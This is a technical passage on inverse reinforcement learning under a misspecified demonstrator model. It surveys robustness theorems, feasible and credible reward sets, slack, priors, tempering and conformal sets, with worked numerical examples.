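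Behaviour alone can't separate the demonstrator model from the reward, even when a learner infers both together. For example, a θ of 0.3 with a habit of −0.7 produces exactly the same choices as a θ of −0.4 with no habit. A general preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner who favours the simplest combination of reward and demonstrator model always has degenerate solutions available.

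### One mistake and the feasible set

A feasible set has no likelihood and no centre, but it can exclude the true reward even faster. In the two-state problem, suppose the true reward is (0, 1). The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, so the feasible set is the half of the square where r₂ ≥ r₁. Then the demonstrator slips once and moves back to state 1. An optimal demonstrator that takes both actions in state 2 must value them equally, so the set shrinks to the diagonal r₁ = r₂, which excludes (0, 1).

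If the demonstrator slips in 1 percent of its choices, the set contains the true reward only until the first slip. The probability that no slip has occurred is 82 percent after 20 choices, 37 percent after 100 and 5 percent after 300.

The smaller set can be mistaken for progress, because a set normally shrinks as the learner finds out more. Andrews and Kwon call this kind of effect "spurious precision" in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*. In econometric models defined by inequalities, standard confidence sets can be misleadingly small if no parameter value satisfies all the inequalities. Andrews and colleagues find that even a set that tolerates some error can be misleadingly small. If the analyst keeps every parameter value whose misfit is below a fixed limit, the set gets narrower as the model fits worse. Once even the best value's misfit exceeds the limit, the set is empty, which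 tells the analyst that the limit was too low. In IRL, the analyst never gets this warning, because the constant reward is always feasible and so the set is never empty.

Using only part of the evidence is not a safe alternative. A learner who sees only the demonstrator's move from state 1 concludes that r₂ ≥ r₁. Another who sees only the slip in state 2 concludes that r₁ ≥ r₂. Each set is larger than the one based on all the evidence, but the two share only the constant rewards. Li, Kédagni and Mourifié (2024), in *Discordant relaxations of misspecified models*, prove more generally that if the data contradict the model, two sets that are each larger than the identified set can have no point in common. Econometricians often use such larger sets because they are easier to compute, and consider this cautious.

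Allowing the demonstrator enough slack prevents small mistakes from having this effect. Kim and colleagues give each of several demonstrators its own limit and keep the rewards that satisfy every limit. Their guarantees assume that no limit excludes a reward in the target set. Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards, so a reward that one wrong limit excludes never returns. If each of 20 limits independently has a 5 percent chance of being too strict for the true reward, the true reward has only a 36 percent chance of satisfying all 20.

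## Which errors about the demonstrator matter

A wrong demonstrator model can still lead to a correct conclusion. In the two-option problem, the learner who assumed twice the true β got the strength of the preference wrong but its direction right. The learner who overlooked a habit got the direction wrong too. Skalse and Abate prove which errors about the demonstrator are harmless for each of the three standard models.

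### Learning from the wrong kind of demonstrator

Skalse and Abate treat a demonstrator model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The learner assumes a function f, while the demonstrator really follows another function g. If the true reward is R∗, the learner sees the policy g(R∗) without sampling error and returns some reward R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model:

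f(R_H) = g(R∗)

The model f is robust to g if every R_H the learner might return is equivalent to R∗, whatever R∗ is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The stricter requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser only requires them to have the same optimal policies.

The definition also requires that the learner's model can explain every policy that g produces, since otherwise the result depends on how the algorithm handles data that are impossible under the model. The learner must also infer a reward equivalent to the true one when its model is right. Without this condition, a model that fails on some policies could satisfy the definition because g never produces them.

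A lemma turns this definition into a usable test. If f meets the last condition, it is robust to g exactly when g amounts to replacing each reward with an equivalent one and then applying f. A model therefore tolerates errors only if the behaviour it predicts depends on some feature of the reward that the chosen standard ignores. The lemma gives these conditions for the standard models:

| Assumed model | The ranking of all policies stays right if | The optimal policies stay right if |
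|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | only β is wrong | the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | only β is wrong | the behaviour fits some reward with the same optimal policies |
| Exact optimality | never | never |

### Why an error in β is harmless to rankings

Under both noisy models, behaviour depends only on β times the reward. A learner with the wrong β therefore infers a multiple of the true reward (up to potential shaping and redistribution), which ranks policies in the same way. This holds even if the true β depends on the reward, for example because the demonstrator is more careful when more is at stake, as long as β is the same in every state. A demonstrator who is more careful on motorways than in car parks still takes the best action most often in every state, so a Boltzmann learner gets the optimal policies right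 but may rank the others wrongly.

Skalse and Abate argue that other noisy models should share this tolerance. Suppose behaviour changes continuously with the reward but does not depend on its scale. The demonstrator would then behave the same way under R, R/1,000 and R/1,000,000, and by continuity under a reward of zero. This holds for every reward, so all rewards would produce the same behaviour. Any useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale, at least for some rewards.

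Whether an error in β invalidates a credible region depends on what the region is meant to contain. In the noisy two-state problem, a region based on the wrong β eventually excludes the true reward, but the rewards it converges to rank policies correctly. If the analyst treats rewards that rank policies the same way as equivalent, the region still contains a reward equivalent to the true one.

### The best action most often

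The Boltzmann model tolerates a much wider range of errors under the looser standard. Suppose the demonstrator chooses among three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and −5. It takes the best one 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first option is best, but also that the other two are equally good. If the first option becomes unavailable, the learner has no reason to prefer the option worth 0.9 to the one worth −5.

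A learner's credible region can exclude the true reward even when the learner identifies the best option. In the two-option problem, let β = 1 and θ = 2.20, so that an attentive demonstrator would choose option a 90 percent of the time. If the demonstrator isn't paying attention in one choice in ten and picks at random, it chooses option a 86 percent of the time, and the learner's estimate of θ converges to 1.82. By a normal approximation, the 95 percent credible interval contains 2.20 in about 53 percent of data sets of 200 choices and in fewer than one in 10,000 data sets of 2,000 choices.

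Strictly, the theorem requires the demonstrator to take every action with positive probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an unobserved action as rare rather than impossible, in which case this requirement matters little.

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator can fail the other requirement, because the action it takes most often is sometimes inferior. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and a driver chooses between two roads. The first leads to a junction where one turning gives 0.2 and the other −10. The second leads to a junction where both turnings give 0. The rest of the trip is the same either way. An optimal driver takes the first road. The maximum-causal-entropy driver gets a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, for randomising at the second junction and almost nothing at the first, so it takes the second road 61 percent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality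 concludes that the second road is better.

Skalse and Abate (2023) couldn't find an intuitive description of the demonstrators for which the maximum-causal-entropy model still gives the right optimal policies. They place its robustness somewhere between that of the other two models.

The assumption of exact optimality tolerates no error, because a demonstrator who takes every optimal action reveals nothing about the reward except which policies are optimal. Suppose the demonstrator follows another model g, and the learner still always infers the right optimal policies. Then, for each reward, g would have to produce exactly the optimal actions, so g would be the optimality model itself. The two-state example is one case of this problem, in which a single slip removed the true reward from the feasible set.

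### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

A learner also needs to know what the demonstrator expects its actions to do and how much it values the future. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed takes the long way round. A learner who assumes the driver knows the bridge is open may conclude that the driver dislikes the bridge. In this framework, the transition probabilities the learner assumes differ from those the driver plans with.

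Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models tolerates such an error, even under the looser standard. Suppose the demonstrator plans with transition probabilities P₂, the learner assumes P₁, and the learner will use the reward in an environment with probabilities P₃. Since P₁ and P₂ differ, P₃ must differ from at least one of them:

- If P₃ differs from P₂, some rewards that produce identical demonstrations have different optimal policies in the new environment. No learner can be right about all of them.
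- If P₃ differs from P₁, the learner's own candidates include rewards with different optimal policies in the new environment, and nothing in the data tells it which to return.

Both steps rely on redistribution over next states. The same argument works for a wrong discount factor, with potential shaping in place of redistribution, as long as the agent's actions affect its next state. The argument depends very little on how the demonstrator chooses, so more realistic models of people are likely to have the same weakness.

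These results worry Skalse and Abate because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a given policy. People may not even have a single discount factor. All three standard models discount exponentially, but Skalse and Abate cite a long line of behavioural research suggesting that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep for short delays and shallower for long ones.

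Restricting the reward can remove the counterexamples if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, and allowing only one transition to have nonzero reward rules out potential shaping. Even then, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong dynamics ranks policies correctly only if, for every reward it considers, its error has exactly the same effect on behaviour as a wrong β, which there is usually no reason to expect.

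### How far a small error can move the reward

The theorems so far treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, but an analyst would often accept a reward that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate therefore repeat the analysis with the STARC distance, which ranges from 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite order. A model is ε-robust to another if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

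For the two noisy models, when ε is below 0.5, the condition is that the demonstrator always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. At ε = 0.1, that reward can differ from the true one by about 20 percent of the true reward's length, ignoring differences in scale, shaping and redistribution.

The habit in the two-option problem fails this test, although it is harmless for most demonstrators. It lowers the log-odds of a by 0.7. If θ is 1.5, the learner infers 0.8, which is at distance 0 from the truth because a is still better. If θ is 0.3, the learner infers −0.4, which is at distance 1. The habit reverses the inferred preference only when θ is between 0 and 0.7, but robustness requires the learner to be nearly right for every θ.

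Skalse and Abate then show that a model is robust to every small change in behaviour if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property when we measure distances between rewards with STARC and distances between policies in any ordinary way. For example, with β = 1, demonstrators with the opposite preferences θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 choose *a* 50.25 percent and 49.75 percent of the time, respectively.

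Skalse and Abate prove that excluding rewards close to zero, by requiring a minimum length for the reward vector, does not help. In the two-state problem, (0.99, 1) and (1, 0.99) are both long vectors, but most of their length comes from a constant that affects no decision. At β = 2, a demonstrator with the first reward moves from state 1 to state 2 about 50.4 percent of the time, and one with the second does so about 49.6 percent of the time.

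Knowing limits on the strength of the demonstrator's preferences does help. If the learner knows that |θ| is at least 0.5, the better option gets at least 62 percent of the choices, so an error of less than 12 percentage points can't make the worse option the more frequent one. In larger problems with a known β, the learner needs both a lower and an upper limit on the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The upper limit is necessary because a demonstrator with very strong preferences rarely takes an inferior action, so its behaviour shows little about how it ranks the inferior ones.

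### Tiny errors in the discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or transition function would lead to nearly correct optimal policies, but left the question open. Their later work shows that there is no such guarantee. However small the error, none of the standard models is ε-robust to it for any ε below 0.5. This is because the demonstrations, or the learner's own model, do not rule out rewards that are at distance 1 from each other in the environment where the learner will use the reward. No single reward can be within ε of two such rewards unless ε is at least 0.5.

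The formula for the feasible set shows where the damage comes from. A maximum-causal-entropy learner can explain the observed policy with any value function V. Let r be the reward it would return for a particular V if it knew the true discount factor γ. This r ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. If the learner assumes γ′ instead, it returns

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ′)E[V(s′)]

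The added term works like a bonus for reaching states with a high V. If values differ by 1,000 between states, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can outweigh the demonstrator's real preferences, as in the detour example. If values differ by only 10, the same error makes the bonuses differ by 0.1.

The theorem therefore describes the worst reward that an unrestricted learner might return. Skalse and Abate point out that assumptions about the true reward alone don't help, because every true reward has a counterpart this bad. But a Bayesian learner weights the rewards in the feasible set by its prior. If the prior makes extreme value functions improbable, most of the posterior probability falls on rewards with modest bonuses, and a small error in the discount factor does limited harm. This protection comes entirely from the prior, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the true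 reward isn't extreme.

### When the reward error is proportional to the model error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also give conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model tightens the bound on the reward error.

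As Skalse and Abate describe them, the conditions are fairly demanding. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most IRL problems unless the analyst adds a normalisation. Many of their results also require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the log-likelihood curves downwards at some minimum rate in every direction, so any large change in the reward noticeably changes the fit. Hong and colleagues leave open whether this usually holds. They also measure error by Euclidean distance instead of STARC.

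The two-option problem shows how much depends on the choice of distance. Suppose β = 1 and a small error in the model changes the frequency with which the demonstrator seems to choose a:

| Frequency of a | Inferred θ | Euclidean error | STARC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.25% becomes 49.75% | 0.01 becomes −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 99.9% becomes 99.99% | 6.91 becomes 9.21 | 2.30 | 0 |

In the first row, the learner picks the wrong option, but the demonstrator loses only 0.01 per choice. In the second, the learner picks the right option but greatly overestimates how much the demonstrator would give up for it. As the frequency approaches 100 percent, an ever smaller error in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large Euclidean error.

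The error in θ is at most proportional to the error in the choice frequencies when those frequencies stay away from 0 and 100 percent. If the demonstrator chooses a between 10 and 90 percent of the time, the log-likelihood per choice has a curvature of at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An error of one percentage point in the frequency then moves θ by at most 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11.

The two sets of results are compatible. A learner can satisfy a proportional Euclidean bound and still reverse a very weak preference, and Skalse and Abate's perturbation theorem relies on this case. Their theorems about dynamics and discounting rely on many rewards fitting equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that only one does. The proportional bound is more useful for a credible region over the reward itself, because it limits how far the region's centre can be from the true reward. The STARC results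 are more relevant to choosing a policy, at least when the loss matters as a share of what the demonstrator could gain.

### Experiments with simulated biases

Worst-case theorems don't measure how much damage a typical human bias does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases in randomly generated decision processes and in a driving task. One learner was given the type and degree of the bias, while the other always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

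When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias, some irrationalities made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless of the actual bias hurt inference much more than any known bias did. The comparison averaged inference performance across environments, so it does not show how often a credible region at a stated level would have contained the true reward.

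One of their examples is a myopic demonstrator in a grid that plans at most four steps ahead. It goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a more distant one. Suppose a reward of 1 is three steps away, a reward of 10 is seven steps away, and γ = 0.9. The discounted values are 0.73 and 4.78, so a far-sighted agent would go to the distant reward. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is far-sighted and acts with little noise concludes that the distant reward is worth less than about 1.5. More demonstrations from the same starting point would only make the learner more confident in this conclusion.

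The learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, and Skalse and Abate report that it can be catastrophic. For example, the two-option problem could have a third option, c, that is available only one time in ten. The demonstrator likes c exactly as much as a, and the reward of each is log 3 higher than that of b. Overall, the demonstrator chooses a 72 percent of the time, b 24 percent and c 4 percent. A learner who thinks c was always available concludes that it is the worst of the three, with a reward 2.8 below that of a. Improving the learner's model of the demonstrator's mistakes would not help, because the demonstrator already follows the Boltzmann model in every choice.

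### Deliberately corrupted feedback

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested whether other kinds of evidence can compensate for a wrong model. Their method extends AVRIL, the variational method whose intervals were too narrow. It learns one posterior over rewards from four kinds of simulated feedback, each with its own likelihood: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, ratings, and stop signals that interrupt bad behaviour.

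They then corrupted the feedback without changing the learner's model of it. The demonstrations and comparisons became noisier than the learner assumed, the ratings got extra random noise, and the supervisor's tendency to stop the agent no longer matched the model. The table gives the average return over ten runs in two grid tasks, before and after each corruption. A score of 100 is roughly optimal, and a random policy scores 0.

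| Corrupted feedback | Cliff grid, this kind only | Cliff grid, all four kinds | Sparse grid, this kind only | Sparse grid, all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stop signals | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four at once | – | 100 → 43 | – | 100 → 50 |

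A learner with all four kinds of feedback still performed well when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals contained an error. An error in the demonstrations more than halved its return in one grid and halved it in the other, and corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once was no worse. Baur and colleagues found the same pattern in a third grid. The results are imprecise because ten runs give standard errors of up to 17 points. If five runs reached the goal and five earned nothing, the score would be 50 with that standard error.

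The result for demonstrations doesn't contradict the theorem that a wrong β leaves rankings intact, because the theorem assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. In these grids, the learner had only one demonstration. A single noisy run may contain several bad moves, and a learner that underestimates the noise gives them too much weight. With enough demonstrations, the bad moves would appear less often than the good ones.

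The design also mixes the effects of noise and of a wrong model. It compares noisier demonstrations that the learner modelled wrongly with cleaner ones that it modelled correctly. Some of the loss would therefore remain even if the learner knew the true amount of noise. Separating the two effects would require a third learner that sees the noisy data and has the right model. The scores measure the return of the learned policy, so they don't show whether the posterior still gave the true reward a reasonable probability.

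### Evidence from people

Baur and colleagues simulated all their feedback and note that real people may be biased, inconsistent or influenced by context in ways that the corruptions they simulated don't capture. Hong and colleagues used human data as well as simulations to check their theory in discrete and continuous control tasks. Their theory concerns the error of a single inferred reward and does not give the coverage of a set of rewards.

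Researchers usually judge the reward in larger applications by its results. The Google Maps project that Rawat and Rust describe produced better routes, which is strong evidence that the learned reward is useful for recommending routes on that road network. But a reward with the wrong scale, or one that treats a habit as a preference, could still produce good recommendations there.

Coverage is harder to measure for people because their true reward is unknown. An experimenter could pay participants according to a known rule, infer a credible region from their choices, and count how often the region contains the rule. But participants might also care about effort, boredom or finishing early, so the payment rule might be only part of their true reward. A region that missed the rule could then still contain their true reward.

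## Enlarging the set to keep the true reward inside

Skalse and Abate proved that the exact optimality model tolerates no error in its assumptions about the demonstrator. The two noisy models tolerate only some kinds of error. An analyst who doubts all three models can assume less about the demonstrator, but the set of candidate rewards then grows, sometimes so much that it is no longer useful.

The habitual demonstrator from the two-option problem prefers option a by 0.3 but chooses it only 40 percent of the time, because b comes first on the menu. With enough data, an ordinary credible region shrinks around a reward difference of −0.4 and excludes the true value, 0.3.

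### Allowing some slack

An analyst who allows a slack of η keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's regret, the score used in reward compatibility, is at most η:

J∗(r) − J^E(r) ≤ η

Slips, habits and short-sightedness are all allowed, as long as they cost the demonstrator at most η in total under its true reward.

In the two-state problem, let the demonstrator start in state 1, and multiply values by 1−γ so that a return is an average reward per step. The demonstrator spends 10 percent of its discounted time in state 1 and 90 percent in state 2. If r₁ is larger than r₂, the best policy is to stay in state 1 and collect r₁, so the regret is

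r₁ − (0.1r₁ + 0.9r₂) = 0.9(r₁ − r₂)

With η = 0.18, the condition r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0 becomes r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.2. The excluded part of the square is a triangle with two sides of length 1.8 and an area of 1.62, out of a total of 4. The set therefore grows from 50 to 59.5 percent of the square.

A much smaller slack is enough to accommodate occasional slips. Under exact optimality, a single slip in state 2 reduced the feasible set to the diagonal. A demonstrator that slips in 1 percent of its choices spends 89.1 percent of its discounted time in state 2 instead of 90 percent. Under a reward that favours state 2, it therefore loses 0.009 times the difference between the two rewards, or at most 0.018. A slack of 0.018 restores every such reward to the feasible set, which then covers 51 percent of the square.

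The habitual demonstrator needs a larger η because it loses 0.3 in the 60 percent of choices where it picks b, an average of 0.18 per choice. With η = 0.18 and unlimited data, the set runs from −0.45 to 0.30, so it only just includes the true reward. It also includes both rewards that favor a and rewards that favor b, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it. The set is less informative than the credible region, but the learner no longer concludes that the demonstrator prefers b.

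Like any regret threshold, a positive η admits rewards that weakly favour either state unless the analyst first rescales each candidate reward so that its best and worst policies differ in return by 1. After rescaling, the demonstrator that slips in 1 percent of its choices has a regret of 0.01 under rewards that favour state 2 and 0.99 under rewards that favour state 1. Any η from 0.01 to just under 0.99 therefore gives the right half of the square.

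### Several imperfect demonstrators

Adding slack makes the reward set less precise, but observing more demonstrators can recover some of that precision. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that observes one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and knows a limit on how suboptimal each weaker one is. For example, a racing team might have data from professionals, test drivers and trainees.

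In the two-state example, the optimal demonstrator takes one action and a weaker one takes another. The optimal choice implies that the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's, and the weaker demonstrator's limit, ξ, implies that the difference is at most ξ. More generally, the limits cap the penalties for actions that the optimal demonstrator avoids. Without them, such a penalty could be as high as 10 when γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1. The cap is at most ξ if a weaker demonstrator always takes the action, but may be as high as 10ξ if it takes the action only 10 percent of the time. A weaker demonstrator that behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information.

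The learner needs extra data to use these limits, because a weaker demonstrator's regret depends on how often it takes each action, whereas for an optimal demonstrator the learner only has to know which actions it takes. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of samples required can rise sharply when the weaker demonstrators behave randomly. Their set is always a subset of the ordinary feasible set, so it doesn't protect against mistakes by the supposedly optimal demonstrator.

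Kim and colleagues, who give each demonstrator k its own limit η_k, don't need an optimal one. Each demonstrator adds one inequality to their linear program, in which a single function v still bounds the return of every policy:

(1−γ) Σₛ μ₀(s)v(s) − r·d_k ≤ η_k

A very bad demonstrator can be informative. Suppose the true reward in the two-state problem is (0, 1), and a second demonstrator stays in state 1 forever, with a regret of 0.9. If the analyst allows this demonstrator a regret of up to 0.9, the set excludes rewards with r₂ − r₁ above 1. Combining this constraint with the first demonstrator's, which has a slack of 0.18, leaves 47 percent of the square. That is less than the first demonstrator alone would leave under exact optimality.

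Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a new demonstrator will shrink the set. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends outside those pairs. The set shrinks if the limit on the new demonstrator's loss is below α/Z. Suppose a reward gives 1/Z to each visited pair and nothing to the others. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/Z, so the limit excludes this reward. With 20 visited pairs and α = 0.3, the limit must be below 0.015. The threshold is this small because Kim and colleagues require rewards to sum to one.

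They also prove two results about how closely the set matches the feasible set of an optimal policy that nobody demonstrated. They measure the mismatch by that policy's largest regret under any reward in the set. One result is that the mismatch is small if the demonstrators can be weighted so that, on average, they visit each state and action about as often as the optimal policy does, and the average of their limits under the same weights is small.

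The other result doesn't need any demonstrator, or average of demonstrators, to be close to optimal. Suppose the optimal policy has a regret above δ under some wrong reward. If a demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy by more than η_k − δ under the same reward, its regret exceeds its limit η_k, which excludes the reward. The theorem requires such a demonstrator for every wrong reward. It also requires the limits to be within δ of the demonstrators' actual regrets under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal.

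Both results assume that no limit excludes a reward in the target set. If the true reward is in that set, this already assumes that the limits keep it. The theorems therefore show how much an analyst can learn from correct limits, but not whether the limits are correct. In the two-state example, lowering the second demonstrator's limit from 0.9 to 0.8 removes the true reward, (0, 1), even though the result looks like an improvement because the set shrinks from 47 to 44 percent of the square.

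Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that work as shortcuts or detours. When each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, the optimal policy's regret under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while under a maximum-entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the regret fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while under maximum entropy it fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

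In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to simple tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. With all five, the learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time, up from 64 percent with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, worse than chance, because it rewarded the demonstrators' common mistakes.

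These are strong results for learning from people who are each good at one thing, but the experiments evaluate one reward chosen from the set, not how often the set contains the true reward. In the grids, every demonstrator had a limit of 0.1, regardless of how many portals it knew. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching validation performance. They acknowledge that the field needs a more principled method.

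### Priors over demonstrator models

A Bayesian learner can keep its probabilistic model and treat parts of it as uncertain. With a prior on β, it doesn't have to know how careful the demonstrator is, but the uncertainty about β makes its interval for θ wide. Virk and colleagues instead fix the length of the reward vector. If the assumed length is ten times too long, their estimator overestimates both the rewards and the temperature tenfold, but still gets the vector's direction right.

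A prior on β does not correct for a habit. The habitual demonstrator's choices imply βθ = −0.4, so if β is between 0.5 and 2, θ must be between −0.8 and −0.2. This interval is wide but still excludes the true value, 0.3.

To allow for habits as well, the learner can average over several demonstrator models m:

p(R|D) = Σₘ p(m|D) p(R|D,m)

Steinhardt and Evans's second learner, which allowed for people who overvalue the present, is a simple version of this. The data change the weights p(m|D) only if some models predict the choices better than others. Suppose the learner gives a prior weight of 80 percent to a model with no habit and 20 percent to one with the right habit. Both models can match the observed 40 percent exactly, so under a flat prior on θ the weights stay at 80 and 20 percent however many choices the learner sees.

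The posterior then has a large peak near −0.4 and a small one near 0.3. A 95 percent highest-density region includes part of the small peak and contains the true reward in about 86 percent of large data sets. If the prior weight on the habit is 2 percent, the region excludes the small peak entirely. The region can therefore exclude the right model, even when it is on the list, if that model has a low prior weight.

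The learner can also put a prior on the size of the habit. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, the 95 percent interval for θ approaches −1.77 to 0.97 as data accumulate. This interval contains the true reward, but its width comes entirely from the prior on habits.

A correct model of a bias can also make the set smaller. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational agent avoids a hole regardless of the rewards nearby, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An optimistic human takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

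A prior over rewards can also help if it assigns low probability to those most affected by errors in the demonstrator model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests choosing a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones, that contains the true reward with probability at least 1−δ. If these errors never move the inferred reward by more than ε within this set, and the algorithm returns a reward from it, the learned reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 1−δ. The analyst can then report every reward within ε of the learned one.

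How often the habit reverses the inferred preference depends on the prior, because it does so only for θ between 0 and 0.7. If θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, it falls in that range with 14 percent probability, so the learner gets the direction right 86 percent of the time. A prior concentrated on weaker preferences would make reversals more likely.

### Tempering

A tempered posterior gives the demonstrations less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

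p_w(R|D) ∝ p(R) L(D|R)^w

This is roughly like having wn observations instead of n, so it widens the region by a factor of 1/√w. With w = 0.1, the learner treats 200 choices by the habitual demonstrator like 20. The typical interval widens from [−0.68, −0.12] to [−1.29, 0.49], and coverage rises from 0.2 to about 91 percent.

The improvement doesn't last, because tempering leaves the centre of the region at −0.4. At 2,000 choices, the same w brings the interval back to −0.68 to −0.12, which excludes 0.3. To keep the true reward inside, the analyst has to reduce w in proportion to 1/n, so that additional data never narrow the region. Choosing w also requires some idea of the size of the error, as choosing a slack does.

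Tempering works well when the learner has counted the same evidence more than once. In the earlier example, where 200 recorded choices reflect only 50 decisions, setting w = 1/4 gives the same width as the sandwich correction.

### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region by checking it against held-out data. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, apply it to decisions such as drivers' choices of route. Each driver picks the best route according to a personal, imperfect perception of the true costs. The learner doesn't need to know how these perceptions are distributed. For a 95 percent set, it proceeds as follows:

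1. Split the recorded decisions into a training set and a validation set.
2. Fit one cost vector to the training set.
3. For each validation decision, find the smallest angle between the fitted vector and any vector that would make the decision optimal.
4. Sort these angles and choose the one just past the 95 percent mark. With 200 validation decisions, this is the 191st smallest.
5. Report every vector within that angle of the fitted one.

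If past and future decisions are independent draws from the same population, and each is optimal under some vector, then with at least 95 percent probability the set contains a vector that makes the next decision optimal. This holds however people misperceive the costs, as long as the sample is large enough to supply the required angle.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the set contains the true cost vector. Ignoring scale, the two-option problem has only two possible strict preferences, one for a and one for b. Suppose the demonstrator prefers a but, because of the habit, chooses b 98 percent of the time. The fitted preference is for b, which makes 98 percent of decisions optimal, so the 95 percent set contains only that preference. The set predicts the next choice at the guaranteed rate but excludes the true preference.

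To limit the loss under the true costs, Lin and colleagues must also assume that people's average perception lies within a known distance σ of the truth. A bias that everyone shares makes σ large, and that bias can't be detected from the decisions alone. The Bayesian regions of Chan and colleagues are meant to contain the true vector, but they require a full model of how the errors arise.

In Lin and colleagues' simulations, coverage of the next decision always met its target with 50 validation decisions, but the sets were larger than necessary. With 100 or 200 validation decisions, coverage was closer to the target. Planning for the worst cost vector in the set, rather than for a single fitted vector, reduced the loss under the true costs by 20 to 30 percent in a routing problem and 40 to 57 percent in a packing problem. Most of this benefit came with a coverage target of just 50 percent.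 The simulated decision-makers' perceived costs were scattered around the true costs, up to a common scale factor, so these results don't show how the method performs when everyone shares a bias.

### Admitting every demonstrator model

If an analyst trusts no particular model of the agent and allows all of them, the feasible set contains every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. For any observed policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy, so no reward can be ruled out. The set is certain to include the true reward, but observing the policy does nothing to narrow it.

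Armstrong and Mindermann cite a bound on how much caution can help a learner with no other information. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The ambiguity behind this bound can remain even after the learner has watched the demonstrator in every environment, unlike the ambiguity that comes from seeing only one.

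A preference for simple explanations doesn't remove it either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that are hardly more complex than the policy itself:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

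They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple. They argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these explanations, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

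The usual reply is that we don't have to allow every possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and call the necessary restrictions normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be derived from observation alone. Slack is one such assumption. Unless the rewards are tiny, it rules out the third explanation, under which the demonstrator does as badly as possible. The other two remain feasible with any amount of slack, because the demonstrator has zero regret under them.

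Evidence from outside the observed choices can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want his money and expect her cards to win it, or she may want Bob to win and believe from his confidence that he will. The steps of her reasoning would distinguish these explanations if an observer could see them and knew what each one referred to. Her behaviour in a hand where she knew Bob's cards might also distinguish them.

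### Learning the biases from data

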